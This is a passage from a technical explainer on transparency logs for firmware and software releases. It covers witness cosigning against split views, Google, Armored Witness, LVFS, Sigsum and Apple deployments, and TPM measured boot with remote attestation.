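Both roots depend on h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆, so both trees contain the same first six entries. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for the log of 1,048,576 entries.

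### Checkpoints

These calculations are only as good as the root hash they end in, so the operator signs it. The signed statement of the log's size and root hash is a checkpoint. Most new logs use a text format from C2SP, a project that maintains shared cryptographic specifications. Here is the example from the specification *tlog cosignature*, with the long values shortened:

```
example.com/behind-the-sofa
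20852163
CsUYapGG...q2I=

— example.com/behind-the-sofa Az3grlgt...AYQ8=
— witness.example.com/w1 jWbPPwAA...qnA==
```

The first three lines give the log's name, its number of entries and its root hash. The operator's signature follows, then one from an outside party. An inclusion proof for a log of this size needs at most 25 hashes.

The specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log operator from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. Anyone who obtains two such checkpoints can show them as evidence of cheating, and the operator cannot plausibly deny signing them without admitting that someone else has the log's key.

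A maker can put the entry's position, the inclusion proof and the checkpoint into one small file and ship it with the firmware. The device can check this file offline with the log's public key, much like a Sigstore bundle. Valsorda calls such files "spicy signatures" because software can use them wherever it now uses ordinary signatures.

### Storing the tree as tiles

Google's TrustFabric team released Trillian, a log program, in 2016. When a client asks a Trillian log for a proof, the server looks up the necessary hashes and sends them. Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* explains why the team has since moved to tiles, the static files that Rekor v2 also uses. Each tile holds a piece of the tree, and clients fetch the ones they need and assemble the proofs themselves.

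pkg.go.dev's *tiles* (2026), the documentation of one program library, gives the dimensions. A tile holds up to 256 hashes of 32 bytes, or 8 KiB, and covers eight levels of the tree. Only the bottom row is in the file, since a client can compute the seven rows above it. In the log of 1,048,576 entries, the leaf hashes fill 4,096 tiles. Each of those tiles reduces to one hash, and the resulting 4,096 hashes fill 16 tiles at the next stage. These reduce to 16 hashes, which go into one last, partly filled tile. To build an inclusion proof, a client downloads one tile from each stage and takes eight hashes from the first, eight from the second and four from the third.

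Fetching the tiles for a 640-byte proof takes nearly 17 KB of downloads, but the server computes nothing, and any web cache can keep a full tile indefinitely because it never changes. A shared tile format also lets people write tools that work with every log that uses it. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, has ended its older logs and now runs tile-based ones, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

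### Split views

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* lists four things that someone has to verify about a log: that an entry is in it, that it has only grown, that everyone sees the same entries, and that the entries are honest. The two Merkle proofs cover only the first two, so an operator can pass both and still show different entries to different people or include dishonest ones.

Suppose Acme runs its own firmware log, and a government orders it to send an altered image to one journalist's router. The log has seven entries. Acme creates two versions of the eighth, the ordinary release d₈ and the altered one d₈′. It computes a root hash for each version, R₈ and R₈′, and signs a checkpoint for each hash. The journalist's router receives the altered image with the checkpoint for R₈′, and everyone else receives the checkpoint for R₈. The router's inclusion proof is valid, and so is a consistency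 proof from the seven-entry log to either eight-entry version. Neither the router nor anyone who reads the public log detects a problem.

This is a split view. No consistency proof leads from R₈′ to any version of the log without d₈′, so to maintain the deception Acme must keep giving the router checkpoints from a private branch. Comparing the router's checkpoint with the public one even once would expose Acme, but the router has nobody to compare with. The Certificate Transparency protocol does not solve this problem. Laurie and colleagues state that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms exist.

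That answer is no use for firmware if the maker is also the operator, since the log is supposed to catch the maker.

### What a witness checks

Witnesses make the comparison on the router's behalf. A witness is an independent party that countersigns checkpoints after checking that the log has only grown. For each log, it stores the operator's public key and the size and root hash of the last checkpoint it signed. Under C2SP's *tlog witness* specification, the operator sends each new checkpoint to the witness with a consistency proof.

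1. It checks the operator's signature on the new checkpoint.
2. It checks that the proof starts from the size it has stored. If the operator used another size, the witness replies with the right one and the operator tries again.
3. It verifies the consistency proof from its own stored root hash to the new one.
4. It replaces the stored checkpoint with the new one.
5. It signs the new checkpoint, adds the time and returns this cosignature.

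The witness has to save the new checkpoint before it signs. Otherwise the operator could send R₈ and R₈′ at the same moment and get both countersigned. If the witness saves first, it accepts the first request and rejects the second, because two logs of the same size with different root hashes can't be consistent.

A witness stores a few hundred bytes for each log and verifies a short proof for each checkpoint without ever reading the entries, so one small server can witness thousands of logs.

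Sigsum (2022), a mailing-list exchange among developers of that open-source logging project, points out that the first cosignature from a new witness is trivial, since the witness has no earlier state to compare. Later cosignatures show that the log has been append-only as seen from that witness, but they don't rule out a split view that nobody has presented to it. A device can be confident that its view is the common one only when several independent witnesses have signed the same checkpoint.

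### How many witnesses to require

Suppose clients accept a checkpoint with cosignatures from any k of n witnesses. To maintain a split view, the operator needs k cosignatures on each branch, 2k in total. Each honest witness signs only one branch, while a dishonest one may sign both. If f witnesses are dishonest, the operator can collect at most n + f cosignatures, and a split view is impossible as long as

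n + f < 2k

Valsorda's keyserver requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, which are run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and his own company, Geomys. With n = 3 and k = 2, the inequality holds only if f = 0. If one witness is dishonest, it can cosign both branches of a forked log while the operator shows a different branch to each of the other two, so each branch gets two cosignatures. One dishonest witness is therefore enough, although Valsorda writes that clients are safe unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log.

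The remedy is for monitors, the parties who read the log's entries, to require more cosignatures than clients do. If clients require k cosignatures and monitors require j from the same set of witnesses, a split view between them is impossible as long as n + f < k + j.

| Clients require | Monitors require | Dishonest witnesses the rule can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
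| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 |
| 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Fails even if all are honest |
| 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 |

Valsorda gives the example of a client that needs only three of ten cosignatures. It can still install updates when seven witnesses are down, but the operator must then regularly supply monitors with cosignatures from at least eight. This suits firmware, since one offline witness shouldn't block a device from getting an urgent fix, while a monitor can wait a few hours for the missing signature.

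All of this assumes that clients and monitors rely on the same witnesses. A contributor to the Sigsum mailing list observed that if clients and monitors trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, the operator can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing.

The witnesses also have to be independent in practice, as rebuilders do. The GNU inetutils project, which maintains a collection of basic network programs, suggested a policy on the Sigsum mailing list that requires three of five witnesses, named AW-1 to AW-5. The names suggest that all five are Armored Witnesses, which are purpose-built hardware devices, in which case one design flaw could affect them all. A reader of the announcement asked whether two logs would be more reliable than one, since a single log is a single point of failure.

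*Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) explains that projects publishing Sigsum proofs for their releases had to give users a policy file to copy or download. This was tedious and easy to get wrong, so Sigsum now ships ready-made policies with its tools. The first one meant for production has three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis. Rudberg acknowledges that the three companies share a parent company. That company, or a court order to it, might therefore influence all three witnesses.

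### Witnesses in service

The Witness Network is a public register that connects logs with witnesses. A log operator asks to join one of its lists, and participating witnesses read the lists and automatically start accepting that log's checkpoints. Several organisations run witnesses this way, but few describe theirs as ready for production.

| Operator | Running | Production witness |
|---|---|---|
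| Google's TrustFabric team (April 2026) | One development and one staging witness | In preparation |
| Geomys | One staging witness | None listed |
| IPng Networks (late November 2026) | One testing and one staging witness | Under construction, without a launch date |
| Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis (February 2026) | One each in Sigsum's policy | Yes, under one parent company |

A staging witness is a test version of the real service. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs and says an outage won't page anyone. Google's team promises not to reset its staging witness or change its keys without good reason, and Transparency.dev invites operators who want a service guarantee to get in touch. Capacity is adequate, since IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports testing its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. But a firmware maker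 could not have found three unrelated production witnesses in this table.

### Old checkpoints

An operator can also hide an entry without creating a second branch. Sigsum (2021) describes a log with six honest checkpoints, a to f, all cosigned by witnesses. When the monitor asks for the latest, the operator keeps returning c. The operator then adds a malicious entry and gets witnesses to cosign checkpoint g, which a client accepts. The operator can keep the monitor at c, so that it never sees the entry, or let it advance so slowly that it finds the entry months later. Every checkpoint is genuine and consistent with the others, so nobody can prove misconduct afterwards.

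Witnesses put the time into each cosignature, and a monitor treats a checkpoint as suspect if its cosignatures are too old. This works only if the operator publishes regularly, so Valsorda's keyserver issues a fresh checkpoint every 24 hours even when there are no new entries. It is easy to forget to check the time. Valsorda's first version of the monitoring tool didn't check it, and he had to add about 15 lines to fix this.

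### Who reads the entries

Witnesses make sure that everyone sees the same log, but someone still has to read it. A malicious release can appear in a log with a valid proof and any number of cosignatures, because neither shows whether the contents are safe.

In 2025, Cloudflare learned that an authority called Fina had issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up internet names. The certificates were in public logs, and Cloudflare runs Certificate Transparency logs itself, but according to CyberInsider nobody discovered them until four months after Fina issued them. There is no evidence that anyone misused them. In a statement quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, Cloudflare said it had "failed three times". Its alerts ignored certificates for numeric addresses, its filters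 were too weak to pick out the important ones, and it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy.

Noise would be a smaller problem for firmware, since a maker might publish a few dozen releases a year. Telling good entries from bad ones is harder. According to Transparency.dev, only a domain's owner can judge whether a certificate is legitimate, but anyone can check the log of modules for the Go programming language, because the rule is that no version may have two different digests. In the firmware log of the USB armory, a small open-source computer, each entry lists the source commit, the toolchain and the binary's digest, so anyone can rebuild the image and compare the digests.

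Outsiders can learn much less from a firmware log if its entries contain only digests. Valsorda considers entry design the most important decision in setting up a log. Entries should let monitors pick out the ones that concern them, but must not contain free text or personal data, because nobody can delete an entry later.

| Possible monitor | What it knows | Why it would look | What it would miss |
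|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's security team | Which releases the maker intended | To catch a stolen key | A special build that the maker itself ordered |
| Rebuilders | Which digests the published source produces | To test the maker's claims | Anything in closed firmware, except that the entry exists |
| Large customers, such as cloud companies | Which images their own devices received | To protect their own machines | Whether an unfamiliar image was meant for someone else |

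The maker has the strongest incentive and the best knowledge, so it is the natural monitor against thieves. But if the maker itself made a special build, the evidence would be a log entry that matches no public release, and only an outsider would report it. The entry gives the outsider a digest but no file, so they have to ask the maker for the image. Valsorda, whose keyserver also logs hashes, says the operator must save the original before logging it, because outsiders cannot tell whether an operator has lost the original or is refusing to hand over a malicious one. A firmware maker that could not produce the image behind a logged digest would be in the same position.

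Monitors have to download every entry at least once because they can't rely on the log's search function. The operator could leave an incriminating entry out of the search results, and an ordinary Merkle tree can't prove that the results are complete. Valsorda's collaborators are working on a verifiable index that would remove this burden, and he expected it to be ready before the end of 2026. Until then, most makers and customers would do better to subscribe to a service that reads the whole log and sends alerts, as Source Spotter does for Go.

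### Logs and blockchains

A blockchain is also a public append-only record built from hashes, but it has no operator, so its participants must agree among themselves which entry comes next. Bitcoin's participants do this to stop people from spending the same coin twice. A transparency log has one operator who decides what to add. Witnesses only check that the operator hasn't rewritten anything, so they need no currency and almost no computing power. The operator can refuse an entry or go offline, but a firmware maker can guard against this by using two logs.

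### Exposure and prevention

A log records a bad release but does not stop it. Suppose a thief steals both Acme's firmware key and its access to the log, then logs a malicious image at noon. Collecting cosignatures adds less than a second, according to Valsorda, and the first router installs the image a minute later with a valid proof. At one o'clock, Acme's hourly monitor finds an entry that matches no release. Acme then has to confirm the theft, withdraw the image and warn customers. Any router that installed the image in the meantime is compromised, but Acme has the exact digest to search for.

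Transparency.dev compares logs to security cameras in a shop. If someone is watching the screens, the guards can stop a thief at the door. Otherwise, the recording only helps the police later.

The device determines whether the thief has to log the malicious image. If Acme's routers accept any image with a valid signature, the thief will leave the malicious one out of the log, and monitors will see nothing wrong. The image can then be discovered only if someone extracts it from a router and finds that its digest is missing from the log. If the routers refuse unlogged images, the thief must either log the image, which publishes the evidence, or give up. Browsers treat certificates the same way. This check prevents secret releases, but monitors still have to catch malicious images that are logged.

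A device can also impose a waiting period, accepting an image only after it has been in the log for, say, two days. The device doesn't need a clock to check this, because the maker can supply one cosigned checkpoint that includes the image and a second, consistent one that witnesses signed at least 48 hours later. The delay gives monitors time to object, but it also leaves every router exposed for two more days when the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

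Refusing unlogged images also makes the device depend on services that may not last as long as it does. IPng Networks had to retire one of its certificate logs because of a software bug. It commits to supporting its current witnesses until December 2029 and will change their keys every year, but a router may stay in service for ten years. Browsers handle such changes through frequent updates. A router needs a way to receive a new list of logs and witnesses, just as it would need Sigstore's new keys, but a thief with the maker's keys could use the same mechanism to replace the witnesses with accomplices.

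## Firmware and binary transparency logs in use

A transparency log can hold any kind of entry, so the value of a firmware log depends on the claims recorded in its entries and on who refuses firmware that has no entry. Google's engineers addressed both questions in a firmware prototype. Their *Firmware Transparency demo design* uses the claimant model, which describes a system by who makes a claim, who relies on it and who can check it. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* applies the same model to web certificates, with the certificate authority as claimant and the browser as believer.

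### Who claims what

In Google's design, the maker signs a manifest, a short file that describes one firmware image. By signing it, the maker claims that the image has a certain digest, that it is the only image for that device, class and version number, and that it works correctly and has no known weaknesses.

The device can check only the digest. Anyone who reads the log can check that each version has only one digest by looking for entries with the same device, class and version but different digests. A maker who builds a special image for one customer must either reuse a version number, which publicly contradicts the claim that the version is unique, or invent a version that no other customer has received. Someone must analyse the image to judge whether the firmware is free of weaknesses, so the log operator also promises to keep a copy of every image listed. The design assumes that makers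 give their firmware to everyone.

| Role | For the firmware | For the log |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The maker | The log's operator, perhaps a chip company, a system integrator or an industry group |
| Statement | The signed manifest | The signed checkpoint |
| Believer | The update program and the device's boot loader | The same programs, and everyone who checks the firmware |
| Verifier | The maker, security companies, researchers, large customers, governments | Other log operators, witnesses, interested enthusiasts |
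| Arbiter, who acts on a false claim | No official body, though the maker risks its reputation and lawsuits | Undecided |

Google did not settle who could exclude a dishonest log. Browser makers do this for certificate logs, but the firmware maker usually decides which logs its devices accept, so a maker that ran its own log would have to exclude that log itself if it were dishonest.

### When the device checks

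In the demo, the maker's publishing tool sends the firmware image and manifest to the log, then packs them with their proofs into an update bundle. A tool on the owner's computer verifies the bundle before writing it to the device. The device is either a USB armory or an emulator that Google calls a toaster. It stores the proofs beside the firmware and verifies them again whenever it starts.

A check at download protects against a tampered server, although the maker's signature already provides most of that protection. A check at installation fails if an attacker controls the computer that performs it, since the attacker can skip it and write any image. Only a check at each start can also catch an image written directly to the storage chip, although the attacker could still replace the boot loader that performs this check. Google therefore expects a real product to put the check in mask ROM,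 which can't be changed after manufacture, or somewhere equally secure. But code in mask ROM can't be updated to accept the new keys that logs and witnesses adopt over the years.

None of the three checks stops an old release with a known flaw, so the device still needs a stored minimum version.

### Pixel phones

Google has logged the factory images of its Pixel phones since the Pixel 6. A factory image is the complete set of system software for one phone model. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, each entry carries the claim that an image is the official one for a named device. The entry has two lines, as in this example for the Pixel 6, with the second line shortened:

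```
google/oriole/oriole:12/SD1A.210817.015.A4/7697517:user/release-keys
4d5e41b7...d0829dbe
```

The first line is the build fingerprint, a readable name that gives the model (oriole is the Pixel 6), the Android version and the build. The second is the VBMeta digest. Android's form of secure boot keeps the expected digests of the phone's partitions, the separate regions of its storage, in signed tables known as VBMeta structures. The Pixel 6 example has a main table, V₀, and three others, for the system, vendor and boot partitions. The VBMeta digest covers all of them:

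d = SHA-256(V₀ || V_system || V_vendor || V_boot)

This 32-byte digest identifies several gigabytes of software. The tables also cover firmware beneath Android, including the 12,288-byte first stage of the boot loader and the software for the processor's protected area. Google's example lists no partition for the modem, the separate processor that handles the phone's radio, so the digest apparently doesn't cover the modem's firmware.

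Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* gives owners a short way to check a phone.

1. Connect the phone to a computer and start adb, Android's debugging tool.
2. Ask the phone for its build fingerprint and VBMeta digest.
3. Write both into a text file in the log's format.
4. Run Google's verifier program, which checks an inclusion proof for this text against the log's checkpoint.
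5. Read the result, which is either OK or FAILURE.

The check relies on values returned by the phone, so a compromised operating system can return the fingerprint and digest of a genuine release, and the check will succeed. Google offers this method as a way to become familiar with the concepts and has a stricter one for owners who want the highest confidence.

Google's *验证方法*, written in Chinese, describes the stricter method. The owner downloads a factory image from Google's website, unpacks it on a computer, checks every partition against the signed tables, computes the VBMeta digest and looks for it in the log. The owner writes the image to the phone only after these checks. A script can do the downloading, unpacking and checking. This method doesn't rely on what the phone reports about itself, but it verifies only the image about to be installed, not what the phone was running before.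 An owner who suspects a special build would overwrite the evidence by installing the new image.

Android's secure boot doesn't consult the log, so a phone will start any image with a valid signature. The log protects owners who check their phone's image against it, and indirectly protects other owners if somebody finds and reports an unlogged image. Google argues that the log also makes attacks harder, because publishing to it is a separate process from signing. A thief with only the signing key can't add an entry.

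Google also says that it audits the code before each release, so an owner who finds an image in the log can trust that its code passed. The log entry doesn't include an audit result or identify the source code, so the owner has only Google's assurance that the audit took place.

Google says owners can skip the consistency proof because third parties verify it continually. It doesn't name these third parties on the page where it says this, but it has published a witness program that anyone can run. The Android Open Source Project says the VBMeta digest can also be used for remote attestation.

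### Google's apps and Android modules

Much of a phone's software changes without a new factory image. Google's Play Store updates apps as well as Mainline modules, which are parts of the operating system that Google can replace separately. In *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, Google extended logging to these modules and to its production apps released after 1 May 2026. Google calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and a log entry "a certificate of intent", because a thief or a rogue employee can validly sign a file that Google never meant to release.

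An app entry contains the file's digest, the type of digest, the package name and the version number. For one file of Google Play services, a background program that many Android apps depend on, it looks like this:

```
66aa2d7b...86958f1a
SHA256(APK)
com.google.android.gms
260834035
```

In Google's worked example, Play services consists of 11 files on one phone, because the Play Store sends each phone the pieces that suit its language, screen and other features. The owner copies all 11 to a computer, computes their digests and checks each against the log. The tool Uraniborg repeats this for every installed package and marks each one true or false. A thoroughly compromised phone could still send the computer clean copies.

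The log records files as they reach the phone, after Google has signed them. This avoids the problem with checking Signal against its source, where verifiers had to strip signatures or explain changes the Play Store had made. But Google claims only that a digest belongs to a specific version of an official Google app.

The format also makes outside monitoring harder. All the files of one release share a package name and version number, and the entry doesn't include the file's name, so several digests for the same package and version are normal. If Google, or an attacker with access to its publishing system, logged an altered file meant for one person, the entry would look like another file from the release. The uniqueness test in the firmware prototype would not work here.

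The app log is also large. Its first version had 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it in its update for the third quarter of 2026. The text of the entries had exceeded the 200 MiB limit for a single file on Google's server. Google can automatically compare the entries with its own release records, which outsiders don't have.

Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* describes almost the same format for modules. It leaves out preinstalled modules on the grounds that the Pixel log covers them, but that is true only for Pixels. On another company's phone, a preinstalled module appears in neither log until Google replaces it through the Play Store.

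An entry can also be missing for a harmless reason. Apps that Google last updated before May 2026 do not appear in the log, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*.

The published instructions for checking a phone against Google's log have a person run the check from a computer, and do not describe a phone that refuses unlogged software. If phones install unlogged files, Google could sign an altered app and send it to one phone without logging it. The evidence would be a missing log entry, which somebody would have to look for. In that case, Google's claim that nobody, including Google, can modify the software it authorises for release without creating a public record is too strong.

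A court might secretly order a company to send one user a backdoored update. *Binaries Under Doormats*, by davek, one of the people behind the project, argues that full binary transparency makes such covert distribution "infeasible". It also calls the log "independently witnessed", but Google's documentation for both the app log and the module log still lists joining a public witness network as a plan. Until that happens, Google could in principle show one phone's owner a different log from everyone else's, so the defence is weakest when the log's operator is under such an order, which is the case it is meant to cover.

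### Armored Witness

The Armored Witness, a small device that cosigns other logs' checkpoints, has a firmware log whose entries name the source. Custodians around the world can install one, and a fault in its firmware would weaken every log that relies on it. Its developers therefore log a manifest with everything needed to repeat the build. A real one, from the log for automatic test builds, includes the following, given here in simplified form from an example by transparency.dev:

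```
Component:       TRUSTED_APPLET
Source tag:      0.3.1709910063-incompatible
Source commit:   9651fc25...26fc1ae5
TamaGo version:  1.22.0
Build settings:  FT_LOG_URL=..., FT_BIN_URL=...
Output:          SHA-256 digest of the compiled file
```

TamaGo is a version of the Go compiler for programs that run without an operating system. The build settings specify the addresses of the log and the binary store. These settings belong in the manifest because a rebuilder who used different ones would get different bytes.

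The project supplies a program that tests these claims. It first checks that the log is consistent with the version it last checked. For each new manifest, it then downloads the source at the named commit and confirms that the tag still points to that commit, since a repository's owner can move a tag. It compiles the source and compares the result's digest with the one in the manifest. A container recipe fixes the rest of the build environment. Anyone can run the program. A mismatch means that the developers' claim is false or that the build isn't repeatable.

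The device also depends on the log when it starts. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* lists verification of the whole start-up sequence, from mask ROM to the running software. The main application, called the trusted applet, must be signed and logged, according to transparency.dev's *ArmoredWitness Applet*. The developers compile the public keys for checking the applet into the small operating system that loads it. This makes the keys easier to change, because a new version of the operating system can carry new ones without any change to the mask ROM.

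Few firmware makers could copy this arrangement directly, because its developers publish the hardware design and all the software, and write the firmware in one language with one compiler. A maker whose image includes a chip supplier's binary blob could list only the blob's digest.

### fwupd and the Linux Vendor Firmware Service

The Linux Vendor Firmware Service (LVFS) is a website where hardware makers upload firmware updates, and fwupd is the program that installs them on Linux computers. Hughes (2025), in *Firmware Update Management with LVFS & fwupd*, reported 140 vendors, 1,800 kinds of device and 120 million downloads, but very few updates for servers.

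LVFS's main protections restrict who can supply an update. According to LVFS's *Claims*, only device makers and chip makers can upload firmware, and fwupd ties each uploader to its own hardware vendor number, so someone who took over the account of Hughski, a small company, could not send firmware to Logitech devices. Makers can also publish the digest that a device should report after an update. If the firmware's licence requires distributors to share source, as the GPL does, the maker must link to the exact source release. Otherwise, the link is optional. LVFS doesn't test whether the source produces the binary.

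LVFS version 1.4.0, released on 24 May 2022, added a feature that builds update metadata into a firmware transparency log. openSUSE's *File libjcat.changes of Package libjcat* records that libjcat, the library that handles fwupd's signature files, gained support for verifying log checkpoints in version 0.2.0, at the start of 2024. libjcat's *NEWS* (2025) lists a record type, added in October 2024, for an entry's position in the log. Neither changelog mentions a rule that makes fwupd reject firmware without a log entry. Without such a rule, the library's support does not hinder an attacker.

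fwupd's *Signing Test Firmware Payloads* explains that the mechanism for trusted certificates has no way to replace or revoke a key, so a log could be useful here. If someone stole a trusted key, a log that fwupd enforced would at least make the theft visible.

Keeping the images available would be a separate task. LVFS began copying public firmware to IPFS, a peer-to-peer file store, in 2021 and stopped in January 2023 because hardly anyone used the copies. Since June 2021, vendor managers have also been able to purge firmware without asking an administrator. A monitor who found a suspicious digest a year later might have no file to analyse.

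### Sigsum and System Transparency

Sigsum logs signed digests and very little else. Signers can't put arbitrary text in an entry, which stops people from filling the log with unwanted material. According to Sigsum, the signer decides what a digest stands for. A monitor who knows a maker's public key can list every entry signed with that key, but can't learn from the log which product or version a digest belongs to.

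A maker has to publish the link to source code separately from the log entries. Sigsum's documentation includes a draft claim that does this for reproducible builds. The publisher publicly promises that a digest X is the output of a reproducible build, and that anyone can look up X in a named repository to find the source and build details. Rebuilders can then test every entry. If the repository has nothing under X, the claim is false, whatever the binary contains.

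Mullvad's design paper, *System Transparency*, applies the idea to whole servers, requiring a server to check the next stage of its start-up with two kinds of key. The owner's keys restrict the server to images the owner has approved, and a key reserved for transparency logging restricts it to images submitted to the log. The paper suggests a first version that would reuse Certificate Transparency logs by registering a web certificate with the image's digest in its name.

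The project's boot loader, stboot, is a small Linux system that downloads an operating system package, verifies its signatures against a trust policy and starts it. According to System Transparency, stboot can replace much of the later part of a PC maker's start-up firmware, and an operator can make logging a condition for booting. Stboot can't replace the earliest firmware, which runs before it and could interfere with its checks. A separate library, *boot-transparency*, lets other boot loaders make similar policy checks and works with more than one kind of log. It can verify proofs offline, for machines that have no network connection at that stage.

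### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests that are too large for a phone. According to Apple's description of the design, the company records measurements of all production software for these servers in an append-only public log. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can read it. The customer's device therefore enforces the policy by withholding data from servers running unlogged software, but it does not prevent those servers from starting.

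Apple publishes the server software as binary images, along with the source code of some security components. Outside researchers can analyse what the servers run, but they can't rebuild the whole image from source.

davek objects that transparency for cloud servers is "security theater" unless it also covers the software on the user's own device, because a compromised phone can intercept the data before any server receives it. He works on Google's rival system, and is hardly neutral when he writes that no other consumer operating system matches Android. The technical point is right, but a log for the servers still protects a user with an honest phone against a dishonest server.

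### Official release or published source

| System | What the log holds | Is the source public? | Can outsiders repeat the build? | Does a device enforce the log? | Who checks that the log is consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's prototype | Signed manifests, with copies of the images | Not required | Not required | Yes, at installation and at start-up | A witness program in the demo |
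| Pixel | Fingerprint and VBMeta digest | Partly | Not part of the claim | No, the owner checks | Third parties that Google does not name |
| Google apps and Mainline modules | File digest, package name and version | Mostly closed for apps, largely open for modules | Not part of the claim | No, the owner checks | Public witnesses planned |
| Armored Witness | Source commit, compiler version, settings and digest | Yes | Yes | Yes, at start-up | Anyone who runs the rebuilding program |
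| LVFS and fwupd | Update metadata | A link is compulsory only under GPL-like licences | Not required | The library can verify checkpoints, but no rule is known | No named witness |
| Sigsum with System Transparency | Signed digests | The signer decides | The signer decides | Yes, if the server's owner sets that policy | The witnesses in the user's policy |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of server software | Some components | No | Yes, the customer's device refuses unlogged servers | Outside researchers can inspect the log |

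Most of these logs can show that a binary is an official release. Only the Armored Witness log records the source commit in the entry and lets anyone check the binary against it, though Sigsum supports the same kind of check when a signer chooses to promise it. Google's *Binary Transparency* states the aim of tracing a binary back to its source "where available", but Google's Pixel and app entries don't name a commit, so a build altered as Orion's was would still pass every owner's check.

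Adding a commit to an entry would take a few dozen bytes. Most of the work is in publishing the source and making the build repeatable, and many makers have commercial reasons not to publish their source. Makers decide separately whether to enforce the log. Apple's devices enforce one for software that is mostly closed, while Google leaves checking to owners even for modules with public source. A maker with closed firmware could still prevent unlogged special builds if its devices refuse them and independent witnesses cosign the log.

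### One mistaken entry and no known catch

Google's *Errata* (2025) reports the one failure on record. On 4 December 2025, while expanding its publishing process, the company entered an internal test package in its production log, at index 39. The entry has to stay in the log, but Google says that to the best of its knowledge nobody released the package to the public.

Google treats the surviving entry as proof that no one can hide malicious entries, but the proof is weak because Google had little reason to remove a harmless test package. The mistake also undercuts the idea of a certificate of intent, because an automatic process logged a file that Google didn't intend to release. An attacker who controlled that process could log a malicious file the same way.

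None of these projects is known to have caught a malicious firmware image through its log. This could be because logs deter attackers, as Google argues, because attackers haven't tried, or because few people are checking.

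## From a published image to the code running on the device

A log entry identifies an image that a maker released, but it doesn't show whether a particular device is running that image. Asking the device isn't enough, because compromised software can give the same answer as a genuine release, as with Google's quick check for Pixel phones. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, an Internet Engineering Task Force guide for makers and operators of routers and switches. The guide is about getting an answer that malicious software on the device can't fake.

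### Three routes

The most direct way to check the firmware is to read it from storage. The owner opens the device, connects a reader to the flash chip that holds the firmware, and copies the contents while the device is off. None of the device's software is running, so malicious firmware can't falsify the copy. The owner then compares the copy with a rebuilt image. If the embedded signatures differ, the owner can use a tool such as romscope, from Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification*, for the comparison.

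Someone has to open each device, which takes time, so this method doesn't suit a data centre with thousands of servers. Some chips keep their firmware in internal storage that an external reader can't access. The copy also shows only what the flash chip held on that day, not what the processor executed.

With secure boot, the device checks the image itself. Microchip's *Generating Root CA Certificate Hash* describes a simple version. Before the device goes into use, someone stores a certificate's 256-bit hash on it. At start-up, code in read-only memory (ROM) hashes the certificate attached to the boot image and compares the two values. If they match, the code uses the certificate's public key to check the image's signature; otherwise, it rejects the image.

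Secure boot accepts any validly signed image and doesn't report which one it loaded, so an outsider who sees a router start normally can't tell which image it is running, or even whether secure boot is on.

Measured boot with remote attestation produces that report. Devices often combine it with secure boot, since a measurement doesn't stop bad code from running.

| | Reading the flash chip | Secure boot | Measured boot with remote attestation |
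|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The owner, with the device open | The device | An outside verifier, over a network |
| What the outsider learns | Which bytes the chip holds | At most, that the image has a valid signature | The digest of each stage that started |
| What happens to a bad image | Nothing, until the owner acts | The device refuses it | It runs, and the report shows its digest |
| What the check relies on | The reader and the flash chip | The ROM code and the stored key | The ROM code, the security chip and its signing key |

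### A measured boot in three stages

Many computers and network devices have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with between eight and 24 registers for measurements. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them, which means that the TPM hashes the old value together with a new measurement:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

According to Microsoft's *TPM Replay*, nothing else can change a register during start-up, and the first 16 registers return to their starting values only when the whole TPM resets.

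Suppose Acme's router starts in three stages (firmware, boot loader and kernel) and uses one register, whose initial value, P₀, is all zeros. Code in the router's ROM hashes the firmware and extends the register with the hash before running the firmware. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader for the kernel.

m₁ = H(firmware), so P₁ = H(P₀ || m₁)

m₂ = H(boot loader), so P₂ = H(P₁ || m₂)

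m₃ = H(kernel), so P₃ = H(P₂ || m₃)

If an attacker has replaced the boot loader, the genuine firmware measures the replacement before running it, so the register holds a different value, P₂′. The malicious boot loader then controls the router and can extend the register with any value, but it can't restore P₂. To reach P₃ it would need some x for which H(P₂′ || x) = P₃, and nobody knows a practical way to find one with SHA-256. Older TPMs that support only SHA-1 offer less protection, because researchers have found different inputs with the same SHA-1 digest.

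The router also keeps an event log, a list of the measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃ (not a transparency log). An outside verifier then checks the router as follows.

1. The verifier sends a random number, so that the router can't replay an old answer.
2. The TPM signs the random number together with the register's value. This signed statement is a quote.
3. The router sends the quote and the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number.
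5. It computes H(H(H(P₀ || m₁) || m₂) || m₃) from the event log and compares the result with the value in the quote.
6. It compares m₁, m₂ and m₃ with the reference values for the release it expects.

The event log needs no signature. If the malicious boot loader edits the log to show the genuine m₂, step 5 gives P₃, but the TPM has signed a different value.

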